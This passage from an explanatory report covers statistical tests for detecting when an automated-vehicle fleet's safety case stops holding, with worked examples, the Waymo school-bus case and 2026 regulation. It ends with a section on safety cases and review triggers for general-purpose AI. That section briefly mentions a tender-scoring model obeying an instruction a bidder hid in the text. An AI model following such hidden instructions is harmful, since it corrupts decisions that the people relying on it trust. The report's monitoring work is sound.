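The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running score of the evidence for a change. Engineers choose two rates, the normal one and the worse one they want to detect. After each window, software updates the score W:

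W(new) = max(0, W(old) + ln(f₁/f₀))

Here f₁ is the probability of the observed count at the worse rate, and f₀ is its probability at the normal rate. For Poisson counts with a normal rate of 5 and a worse rate of 10, the logarithm simplifies to 0.693x − 5, where x is the number of misses in the window. The test then works as follows:

1. Start with W at 0.
2. After each window, add 0.693x − 5. Eight or more misses raise the score, and seven or fewer lower it.
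3. If the score is negative, reset it to 0. Otherwise a long good record would build up a credit that a later deterioration would first have to use up.
4. Raise the alarm when W exceeds a threshold b.

With b = 6.9, an invented run of windows might look like this:

| Window | Misses | Amount added | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −1.53 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | +0.55 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 4 | −2.23 | 0 |
| 4 | 11 | +2.62 | 2.62 |
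| 5 | 9 | +1.24 | 3.86 |
| 6 | 10 | +1.93 | 5.79 |
| 7 | 12 | +3.32 | 9.11 (alarm) |

The single-window trigger of six misses would have fired in window 2, and the trigger of 14 would not have fired at all.

The threshold controls false alarms. If nothing has changed, the average time between false alarms is at least e^b windows, so b = ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 guarantees an average of at least 1,000. After a change, the score has to climb from about 0 to b, which gives the approximate delay:

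delay ≈ ln(average time between false alarms) / information per window

The information per window, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average amount that one window adds to the score after the change. For a doubled rate it is 10 × 0.693 − 5 = 1.93. With one false alarm per 1,000 windows, the formula gives these delays:

| Rise in the miss rate | Information per window | Delay in miles | Delay for the fleet |
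|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.93 | 3,600 | 17 hours |
| 50% | 0.54 | 12,800 | 2.6 days |
| 10% | 0.024 | 285,000 | 57 days |

A single vehicle that drives 50 miles a day would need more than 15 years to detect the 10% rise.

Making false alarms rarer only slightly delays the detection of large changes. Making them ten times rarer delays the detection of a doubled rate by only 1,200 miles, but it adds 95,000 miles for a 10% rise. Operators also need each claim to produce few false alarms because a safety argument has many claims. If 100 claims each produce one false alarm per 1,000 windows, engineers face one every ten windows, or every two days for this fleet. Making each claim's false alarms 100 times rarer brings the total back to one per 1,000 windows and raises the delay for a doubled rate from 3,600 to about 6,000 miles.

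*Beyond boundaries* (2024) credits Gary Lorden with the first proof, in 1971, that CUSUM's worst-case average delay is nearly the shortest any test can achieve under the same assumptions when false alarms are very rare. Halme and Koivunen add that Moustakides later proved it is exactly the shortest, even when false alarms are not rare. A related test, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, adds up the evidence for every possible starting time of the change instead of using only the most likely one. In Halme and Koivunen's simulations, it was faster than CUSUM when the change came later in the run, but slower in the worst case.

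### What the delay formula leaves out

The formula holds in the limit where false alarms are very rare and the size of the change is fixed. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) studies changes that become fainter as the false-alarm requirement becomes stricter, which the standard result doesn't cover. This matters for the 10% rise, where the score moves so slowly that b = 6.9 produces far fewer false alarms than one per 1,000 windows. If engineers lower b until false alarms average exactly one per 1,000 windows, a closer approximation puts the delay just under 100,000 miles. The figure for a doubled rate hardly changes.

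The formula also assumes a sudden change, independent windows and a normal rate that engineers know exactly. In practice, engineers estimate the normal rate from test drives. If there were 50 misses in 10,000 miles of test driving, the true rate could easily be 5.7 per 1,000 miles instead of 5, and the statistical test might then report a rise that never happened.

Engineers also have to guess the size of the change. At a rate of 5.5, the score in the example still falls on average, so a test designed for a doubled rate catches a 10% rise only by chance. Halme and Koivunen describe two remedies: software can run a separate CUSUM for each possible change and raise the alarm when any of them crosses its threshold, or it can estimate the new rate from recent windows. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) instead proposes a single test designed for the least favourable case in a range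 of possibilities, which has a longer delay than a test designed for the actual change.

### Looking at the same test repeatedly

Engineers who know ordinary statistics might prefer a significance test. At the 5% level, such a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm if they collect a fixed amount of data and test it once. A monitor tests the growing data again and again, and each look gives chance another opportunity. For normally distributed data tested after each equal batch, the classic figures are:

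| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

The chance of a false alarm grows more slowly than it would with independent tests, because successive looks share most of their data, but it still approaches 100% if the looks never stop. If the fleet operator tested after every window, it would take 100 looks in 20 days. The alarm would still display "p < 0.05", which would badly overstate the evidence.

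### Tests that remain valid at any time

Anytime-valid methods limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often someone checks the data. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains them as a series of bets. A bettor starts with $1 and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, so the bettor cannot expect to make money, and the chance that the bettor's wealth ever reaches c dollars is at most 1/c. Setting the alarm to go off at $100 therefore limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 1%. Statisticians call the record of the bettor's wealth an e-process.

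For G2, the bettor could multiply the money after each window by f₁/f₀, the same ratio that CUSUM uses. This is CUSUM without the resets, so losses from normal windows carry over. If the rate doubles at the start, the money reaches $100 in about 2.4 windows. If 20 normal windows come first, the bettor loses almost everything and then needs about 18 windows at the doubled rate to reach $100. Practical methods reduce such losses by spreading the money over several strategies, including one that does not bet.

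CUSUM avoids the problem but has a weaker guarantee, since it will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough. An operator who can tolerate an unnecessary investigation every 200 days may prefer CUSUM. A 1% limit on the lifetime chance of a false alarm makes more sense if each alarm grounds the fleet.

Conformal martingales apply the same betting idea without a formula for the normal and worse rates. Software scores how unusual each new result is, for example by the size of a prediction error, and ranks that score against earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. Prinster and colleagues express the rank as a number p between 0 and 1, with smaller values for more unusual results. A bet on unusual results multiplies the wealth by 1.5 − p. A result with p = 0.04 multiplies it by 1.46, while a typical result with p = 0.5 leaves it unchanged.

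A confidence sequence is a range, recalculated as data arrive, that has a stated probability of containing an unknown average at every moment. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes how Podkopaev and Ramdas use one to monitor a deployed model. They calculate an upper limit on the model's error rate before deployment and a lower limit on its average error rate since deployment. If the lower limit exceeds the upper limit, the model has probably become worse.

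That average covers the whole period since deployment, so a long good record can hide a recent problem. Suppose the fleet drives 1,000 windows at 5 misses each before the rate doubles. The average passes 5.5 only after another 111,000 miles at the doubled rate, and statistical uncertainty adds further delay. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) describes a monitor that instead uses bets to collect evidence about each possible setting of a model's decision threshold, and marks the settings that break the risk limit as unreliable.

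### Detection delays on deployed models

Prinster and colleagues measured how much the stronger guarantee delays detection. They trained neural networks on three data sets and used them to predict ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time. They then changed the relationship between inputs and correct answers and counted the observations until each monitor raised an alarm. The anytime-valid monitors had at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The others, which Prinster and colleagues call "scheduled", allowed one false alarm per 20,000 observations on average. The table gives average delays over 200 runs.

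| Data set | Martingale, anytime-valid | Error tracking, anytime-valid | Martingale, scheduled | Error tracking, scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The stronger, anytime-valid guarantee lengthened the delay by only 13% to 22% for the martingales, but about four- or fivefold for the monitors that tracked prediction errors directly.

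A fast martingale can also raise an alarm over harmless changes. In another test on the medical data, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of patients after 500 of 3,000 observations. The predicted ranges remained as reliable as before, but the standard martingale raised an alarm. Their version, which gives more weight to earlier data that resemble the new inputs, raised none. A second martingale monitors only the inputs, which helps engineers find the cause of an alarm. If both martingales raise an alarm, the inputs have moved too far for the model to adapt. If only the main one does, the relationship between inputs and correct answers has probably changed.

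On photographs with increasing brightness distortion, the weighted version did not respond to mild distortion, responded to moderate distortion without raising an alarm, and raised an alarm when distortion was severe. This is useful only if the deployed system adapts in the same way as its monitor. If the invented vehicle's monitor adjusted to glare but its detector did not, the monitor might not raise an alarm even as the detector missed more people.

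### Missing ground truth

All these tests depend on knowing whether each output was correct. Prinster and colleagues' data sets include the correct answers. For G2, the operator can check outputs only against the lidar or by having people review recordings, and both methods affect the trigger.

If the lidar reveals only half of the misses, the recorded rate rises from 2.5 to 5 when the true rate doubles from 5 to 10. Each window then provides half as much information, so the delay grows from 3,600 to about 7,200 miles, provided the lidar's share stays constant. Human reviewers may find more misses but take longer. If they are two weeks behind, the fleet drives 70,000 miles before the first relevant count reaches the test, and the statistical delay hardly matters.

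Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few human labels with many automatic ones. In an invented example, a larger neural network labels 10,000 pedestrians, and according to those labels, the detector missed 4% of them. People label another 200 and find that the detector missed 5%, while the network's labels for the same 200 give 3%. The network's labels therefore understate the miss rate by 2 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 6%. This correction removes the bias in the automatic labels, while their large number reduces random variation.

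Zhang and colleagues tested this on an image classifier while gradually adding noise to its images. At each step, the monitor received one correctly labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones. The classifier's average error passed the permitted limit at step 600. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the labelled images did so at about step 800. A third monitor, which used no labels, raised no alarm during the test.

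They also monitored a language model that answered exam questions, and made the questions harder from step 200. The error passed its limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500 instead of 530. The alarm came earlier with better automatic labels, on average at step 509 with the weakest labelling model and step 450 with the strongest.

These gains are modest, and in the main tests Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. A stricter limit would lengthen the delays. The correction also works only if the human labels come from a random sample of the same data. For the vehicle, that sample has to include images in which no software found anyone, because those could contain people that all the software missed. An operator who labels only reported incidents will get a biased correction.

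*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on systems that make risk decisions, finds that nobody has applied anytime-valid statistical methods to judging whether governance evidence is still sufficient.

### Skipping observations while the score is low

Reviewers' time is limited, so an operator may want to examine only some of the recordings. Banerjee and Veeravalli (2012), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings*, modify CUSUM to decide which observations to skip:

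1. While the score is 0 or higher, take every observation and update the score as usual.
2. If the score falls below 0, keep the negative value instead of resetting it.
3. Skip observations and add a fixed amount μ to the score for each one skipped.
4. When the score reaches 0, start observing again.

With μ = 0.5, four misses in the first window bring the invented fleet's score to −2.23, and the reviewers skip the next five windows. Seven misses bring it only to −0.15, and the reviewers skip one window. They wait longer when the evidence is better, much as a self-triggered monitor waits longer when a drone is far from its geofence.

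Engineers can choose μ based on the share of observations they have the capacity to examine. Banerjee and Veeravalli approximate this share as μ/(μ + D), where D is the average amount by which a normal observation lowers the score. In the example D is 1.53, so the reviewers would examine about a quarter of the windows. The approximation does not account for rounding up each pause, so the true share is somewhat lower.

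Skipping observations never makes false alarms more frequent than in ordinary CUSUM with the same threshold, because the modified score is never higher. It lengthens the detection delay, but the added delay stays bounded however rare false alarms have to be. In Banerjee and Veeravalli's simulations, using half the observations added little delay, and using a quarter added about six time steps. Skipping observations at random was considerably worse.

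A change can also begin during a pause, so Banerjee and Veeravalli let engineers set a lower limit on the score. With a limit of −2 in the example, no pause lasts longer than four windows. That is less than a day for the fleet, which might be acceptable for G2 but not for a fault that could cause a collision within seconds.

Reviewers who can follow only one vehicle at a time can use a similar rule to choose which one to examine. Halme and Koivunen describe a method of observing one data stream until its CUSUM score either returns to 0 or crosses the threshold. If it returns to 0, the reviewers move on to the next vehicle.

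### Clustered misses and changing conditions

Misses are rarely independent. If the detector fails to recognise a group of people in dark coats, it may miss all of them at once. Suppose misses always come in pairs but the average remains 5 per 1,000 miles. Six or more misses then occur by chance in 46% of windows instead of 38%. The effect on CUSUM is much larger, because its score counts each pair as two separate pieces of evidence. With b = 6.9, the guaranteed average time between false alarms falls from 1,000 windows to about 32. Counting each incident once, however many people it involves, would solve this problem but would not help with misses that cluster over longer periods, such as a week of fog.

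Changing conditions can raise the miss rate even when the detector has not changed. In an earlier example, a detector missed 2 pedestrians per 1,000 miles in most conditions and 9 on wet nights, which made up one seventh of its mileage, for an overall rate of 3. If a rainy autumn raises that share to three sevenths, the overall rate becomes 5. An alarm would be correct, but going back to the previous software would be the wrong response if that version were no better in the rain. In a dry summer with no wet nights, the detector could worsen from 2 to 3 misses per 1,000 miles in ordinary conditions without changing the overall rate of 3. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in monitoring credit-risk models, where a different mix of cases can change a model's measured performance.

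A separate test for each situation avoids these errors, but some situations have very little data. The object detector that Herd and colleagues tested found 65% of about 24,650 people in a set of road images. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found only 5 of 22. That suggests a serious weakness, but 22 cases are too few to measure it precisely. For trucks on foggy nights, the data contained a single case, which the detector missed, so a simple percentage would put its success rate at zero.

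### Events too rare to count

G1 is meant to prevent collisions with pedestrians, but these are too rare to serve as a practical trigger. Suppose the approved rate is one per 100 million miles (an invented figure). The fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without such a collision to show with 95% confidence that it meets this rate. At 5,000 miles a day, that would take 164 years. Herd and colleagues also consider mileage alone impractical as evidence about rare catastrophic events.

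Operators therefore rely on leading indicators, such as how often a detector misses a pedestrian, and assume that these rise and fall with the risk of a collision. That assumption is hard to test for the same reason. If new software halved the number of misses but made the remaining ones more dangerous, a trigger based on the miss rate would not fire, even if collisions had become more likely. Engineers can make this error less likely by recording how close each missed pedestrian was and whether another sensor detected the person in time, but dividing the misses into more categories leaves fewer events in each.

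## Re-checking a whole fleet: scheduled reviews, releases and incidents

When a fleet has too few collisions for their number to show whether its safety case still holds, people have to judge. They read incident reports, compare indicators, question assumptions and decide whether the vehicles may keep operating as before. This review takes days or months, but only this kind of re-check can revise the argument's reasoning, such as the assumption that fewer missed pedestrians mean fewer collisions.

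Many developers are poorly prepared for re-checking. In the experience of Loba and colleagues, companies in the car industry commonly write the safety argument only after design and testing are finished. They propose a life cycle in which engineers start the argument with the first concept and keep monitoring and updating it after deployment. One of their reasons is that other people will scrutinise the argument again if an accident leads to a liability claim.

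### What starts a review

The operator of the invented fleet of 100 vehicles might plan for five occasions. All the time limits are invented.

| Occasion | Who acts | First step | Time limit for the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | Safety engineers and an independent assessor | None | Every three months |
| New detector software | Developers, then the assessor | Keep the old version on the road | Before release |
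| New operating area | Operator and test drivers | Keep the vehicles out | Before the first passenger trip |
| SPI violation | Safety engineers | Restrict the affected vehicles or streets | One week |
| Collision or near miss | Operator, and the regulator if the law requires a report | Restrict or stop vehicles within hours | First findings in three days |

The operator chooses when to release software or enter a new area, so engineers can do the review before any claim becomes false. A new area may need a larger review than a software release. If the operator wants to serve a suburb without pavements, context C1 (mapped town-centre streets) has to change, and engineers must check whether each piece of evidence beneath it also applies to people walking in the road.

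A review triggered by an SPI violation or an incident starts only after the problem has appeared. The calendar review is meant to catch changes that nobody reported, like the school in the earlier example.

### Reviewing a software release

A release is easy to detect, but replacing the old test results takes a lot of driving. Suppose the developers want a test that has a 95% chance of rejecting a detector that misses 5 people per 1,000 miles, and a 95% chance of accepting one that misses 3. They need about 11,000 miles of driving, and should accept the detector if it misses at most 42 people. Five test cars that each drive 50 miles a day would take 44 days. If new software comes out every two weeks, the cars will never finish testing one version before the next arrives.

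The fleet could cover the distance in just over two days by running the new detector in the background, without letting it control the vehicles. Reviewers would still have to find the people it missed. This method is also a weak test of changes to the driving itself. If a new version brakes later, pedestrians may react differently, and journeys driven by the old version would not show that.

The choice of comparison matters as much as the mileage. Suppose the operator accepts any version that misses no more than 10% more pedestrians than the one before, and each version misses 8% more. Every release passes, but after seven of them the miss rate has risen from 3.0 to 5.1 per 1,000 miles and G2 is false. If the reviewers had compared each version with the approved test result instead, the second release, at 3.5, would have exceeded the trigger of 3.3.

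### Gradual drift from the approved risk

Risk can rise gradually in the same way when the software stays the same but people relax precautions one at a time. This is the practical drift that Denney and Pai want to contain. They compare it to keeping up with traffic that is over the speed limit, which is not always unsafe but is generally riskier.

Besides the slope of the risk ratio described earlier, their indicators of drift include counts of how often each safety measure fails. Software can calculate such a metric from the latest mission or from the system's whole service life, and the two results differ when drift is under way. If the invented fleet's miss rate is 3.1 in its first month and rises by 0.1 every month, it reaches 4.2 in the twelfth month, but the year's average is only 3.65.

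At that speed, the monthly rate passes 5 after about 20 months, so engineers would have six chances to notice the trend with quarterly reviews but only one with yearly reviews.

Denney and Pai also set limits for particular operating conditions. The overall target for the self-taxiing aircraft is one runway departure per million taxi operations. If a tenth of all operations take place in one set of conditions, such as dusk on a wet runway, Denney and Pai set the limit there at one departure per 100,000 operations. Departures at that rate would use up the whole target, even if none happened in other conditions. With ten equally common sets of conditions and the same limit for each, there could be ten departures per million operations overall without exceeding any limit. Reviewers therefore have to divide the target among the conditions or watch the overall indicator as well.

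A review can also justify relaxing a precaution. Denney and Pai want their framework to identify such precautions, although they concentrate first on measuring how the risk has changed. If an informal habit of waiting longer before disengaging the camera-based steering turns out to be harmless on a dry runway in clear weather, the operator can propose it as a change to the safety case, and assessors would then examine it.

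### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

Waymo, the largest US operator of driverless taxis, went through most of this loop in autumn 2025. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop sign extended. On 22 September, a Waymo vehicle in Atlanta drove around such a bus while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation in mid-October.

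In Austin, Texas, the problem had begun earlier. The school district counted 19 illegal passes between the start of the school year in August and late November. Five happened in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software to solve the problem. The district asked Waymo to keep its vehicles away from schools when children were getting on and off buses. In December, Waymo filed a formal recall whose remedy was software it had already installed by 17 November. More illegal passes followed, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry.

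| Step | Time since the Atlanta event |
|---|---|
| First passes in Austin | About a month before |
| Federal investigation | Under 4 weeks |
| Software in the later recall installed | 8 weeks |
| Recall filed | About 11 weeks |
| Second federal investigation | About 4 months |

Much of the evidence came from the district's cameras on school buses. These did not depend on the taxis' own perception, so they could record a violation that a taxi's software had not recognised as one.

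The good overall safety record did not reveal the problem. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a UK Government consultation on safety principles, cites Waymo's research on 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. The research found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, and Waymo also claims 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Passing a stopped bus rarely injures anyone, so a fleet can do it repeatedly without changing these figures. An indicator for this behaviour has to count passes per encounter with a stopped bus.

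A failed fix can also easily look like a success on such an indicator. Suppose a fleet wrongly passes one stopped bus in 100 (an invented rate), and the new software changes nothing. There is still a 37% chance that the next 100 encounters will all go well. To show with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen below one in 1,000, the operator would need about 3,000 encounters in a row without wrongly passing a bus. Until then, keeping the vehicles away from schools at the riskiest times would protect children whether or not the fix worked.

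### What the rules require in December 2026

UL 4600, a voluntary standard, calls for developers to maintain the safety case throughout the vehicle's life and to use safety performance indicators (SPIs) as feedback on the case's claims. Loba and colleagues cite other researchers who interpret UL 4600 as building the product around the safety case. Those researchers say ISO 26262 can be interpreted as leaving the argument until just before deployment.

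In June 2026, a forum hosted by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted international rules that make the safety case a legal requirement. According to the session reports on GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. A safety case can lose its support at any time, whereas a vehicle that only had to pass a test would have little to re-check until its design changed.

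These rules require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system for the whole life of the driving system and to monitor and report its performance continuously (UN News, 2026). "Continuously" here means throughout the vehicle's service life and does not set an interval between re-checks. The rules also include event triggers, because manufacturers must report "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

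None of this was binding in December 2026. The forum voted on two versions, one for each of two international agreements. The first is draft UN Regulation 185, for countries that approve vehicle types and recognise one another's approvals. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives these countries six months to object. The regulation will be considered adopted and enter into force unless more than a fifth of them object. The earliest it can take effect is the end of January 2027, and a UNECE official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects it to take effect that month.

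The second version is a global technical regulation, which has no direct legal force. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country that signed the relevant agreement is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and must give a reason if it decides that it cannot. The United States is one of these countries. Its existing federal scheme for automated driving is triggered by events, with companies reporting crashes to the regulator. In 2026 NHTSA asked for approval to collect these reports for three more years, with shorter requirements focused on safety-critical information.

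A 2022 European Union regulation already requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to have a safety management system and to report specified data from vehicles in use to the authorities that approved those vehicles.

Britain combines annual reviews with investigations triggered by incidents. The Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024 (CMS, *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). Section 38 requires the transport secretary to assess the performance of the country's self-driving vehicles and publish a report every year. A separate regulator will be able to demand data and impose penalties, and may use the safety principles when deciding whether to investigate an incident. Most of this system still needs secondary legislation, which the UK Government expected by the second half of 2027 (*Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*). The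 principles are still a draft, and BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expects them to go before Parliament in 2027.

China plans to introduce safety requirements for automated driving in July 2027. Li Jun, a professor at Tsinghua University, told Sina Auto (新浪汽车, 2026) that they will make monitoring and reporting after deployment a legal duty. Li expects regulators to move from checklists to asking why a vehicle is safe within its ODD and which premises the answer depends on. A later review has to re-examine those premises. China's delegate told the UN working party that the national rules build on the international draft and add more detailed provisions.

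| Rules | Status in December 2026 | What leads to a report or review |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | SPI violations and changes to the system |
| UN Regulation 185 | Open to objections until late January 2027 | Critical and significant occurrences, audits, ongoing monitoring |
| EU regulation | In force | A duty to report data from vehicles in use |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Law, but awaiting detailed rules | A yearly assessment, and incidents that the regulator investigates |
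| China's safety requirements | Planned for July 2027 | A duty to monitor and report after deployment |
| US crash reporting | Renewal requested in 2026 | Crashes |

After reporting events to a regulator, an operator still has to re-check its safety case by connecting each event with the claims it affects. Britain's yearly assessment, for example, covers the general performance of all authorised vehicles, so the national figures could improve while one company's safety argument loses its support.

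The yearly assessment may also have few collisions to measure. The UK Government decided against a numerical safety target because the first deployments will be too small for statistically significant results, and because collision figures are available only after harm has occurred. At the collision rate assumed earlier, the invented fleet would have one collision with a pedestrian about every 55 years, but about 5,500 missed pedestrians every year, enough to measure the miss rate to within 3%. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from an industry association, supports the draft principles but asks for objective metrics and clear requirements for evidence. Leading indicators such as a miss rate could provide both, although regulators would need a way to compare companies that define a miss differently.

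### The cost of reviewing and the cost of delay

A late review can let failures accumulate that an average does not show. In the earlier example, the invented fleet missed 40 pedestrians in 2,000 miles near the new school. At its usual mileage, the fleet drove that distance in ten days, so it missed four pedestrians a day, where the rate in G2 would allow one. If the problem could be found only at the quarterly review, it would last 45 days on average, with 180 misses near the school.

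Reviews delay improvements as well as adding to the cost of engineers' salaries. Suppose a new detector would reduce the number of pedestrians missed from 3 to 2 per 1,000 miles, in a fleet that drives 5,000 miles a day. Each day of review then leaves five more pedestrians undetected, and a 30-day review leaves 150. Similarly, the UK Government expects that setting stricter standards than the international rules would delay deployment and its road safety benefits.

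The earlier formula for the cheapest interval between checks could balance these costs if the losses built up slowly and the operator could put a price on them, but a failure to detect a child is harder to price than a refunded fare. The operator can often avoid the dilemma by separating the first response from the review. The streets near the school account for 200 of the fleet's 5,000 daily miles, so closing them to the fleet would cut its mileage by about 4%. The operator could do that within hours, on weak evidence, and give the engineers a month to find the cause. The same reasoning favours releasing a promising detector to a few vehicles first.

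This works only while restrictions cause little disruption and are easy to reverse. If the suspected fault could affect every street, the quick response is to stop the whole fleet, and the operator will want stronger evidence before doing so. A restriction can also become permanent through neglect, so the engineers should give it an expiry date that forces them to finish the review.

### The same choice for general-purpose AI

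Developers of general-purpose AI systems, such as large language models, have begun to write safety cases and must also decide when to revisit them. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes a "dynamic safety case management system" that borrows from automated driving. It combines safety performance indicators (SPIs) with arguments that software can check for consistency, so that when the system or its test results change, people can see which claims they need to revise. The paper's example is a safety case about whether a model could help someone carry out cyberattacks.

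*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the transfer is difficult. Engineers design a braking system to a specification, but developers discover many of a language model's abilities only after training it. The model's risks can also change when developers fine-tune it (train it further on selected examples), when the software around it changes, or when people put it to a new use. There is often no established correct answer to test against, so developers tend to argue in safety cases that the model is no worse than an existing system or human procedure. That claim can become false when the system or procedure used for comparison changes, even if the model stays the same.

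Some developers have scheduled re-checks using both elapsed time and a measure of capability. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the AI company Anthropic called for a full assessment when a model's "effective compute" (the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. In its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised their policies.

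A compute threshold resembles the triggers that fire when a value changes by a set amount. It works only if compute is a good guide to dangerous abilities. A model that gains access to a web browser or a company's files may become much more dangerous without further training. The time limit covers some of these cases, but up to several months late. A review before each new tool or use would cover them without the delay, like the review before the invented fleet enters a new suburb.

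Organisations that build on another company's model have less control. Lee and colleagues point out that the supplier may update the model without notice, which undermines the assumption that an organisation can freeze the version it assessed. This is assumption A2, but without a reliable version number to monitor. Lee and colleagues apply their approach to a government system that evaluates tenders. An agency running such a system could ask its supplier for a fixed version, or give the model the same 200 old tenders every morning and start a review if its scores changed. This test would probably catch a broad change in scoring, but not a new weakness that none of the old tenders exposed, such as obeying an instruction that a bidder had hidden in the text.
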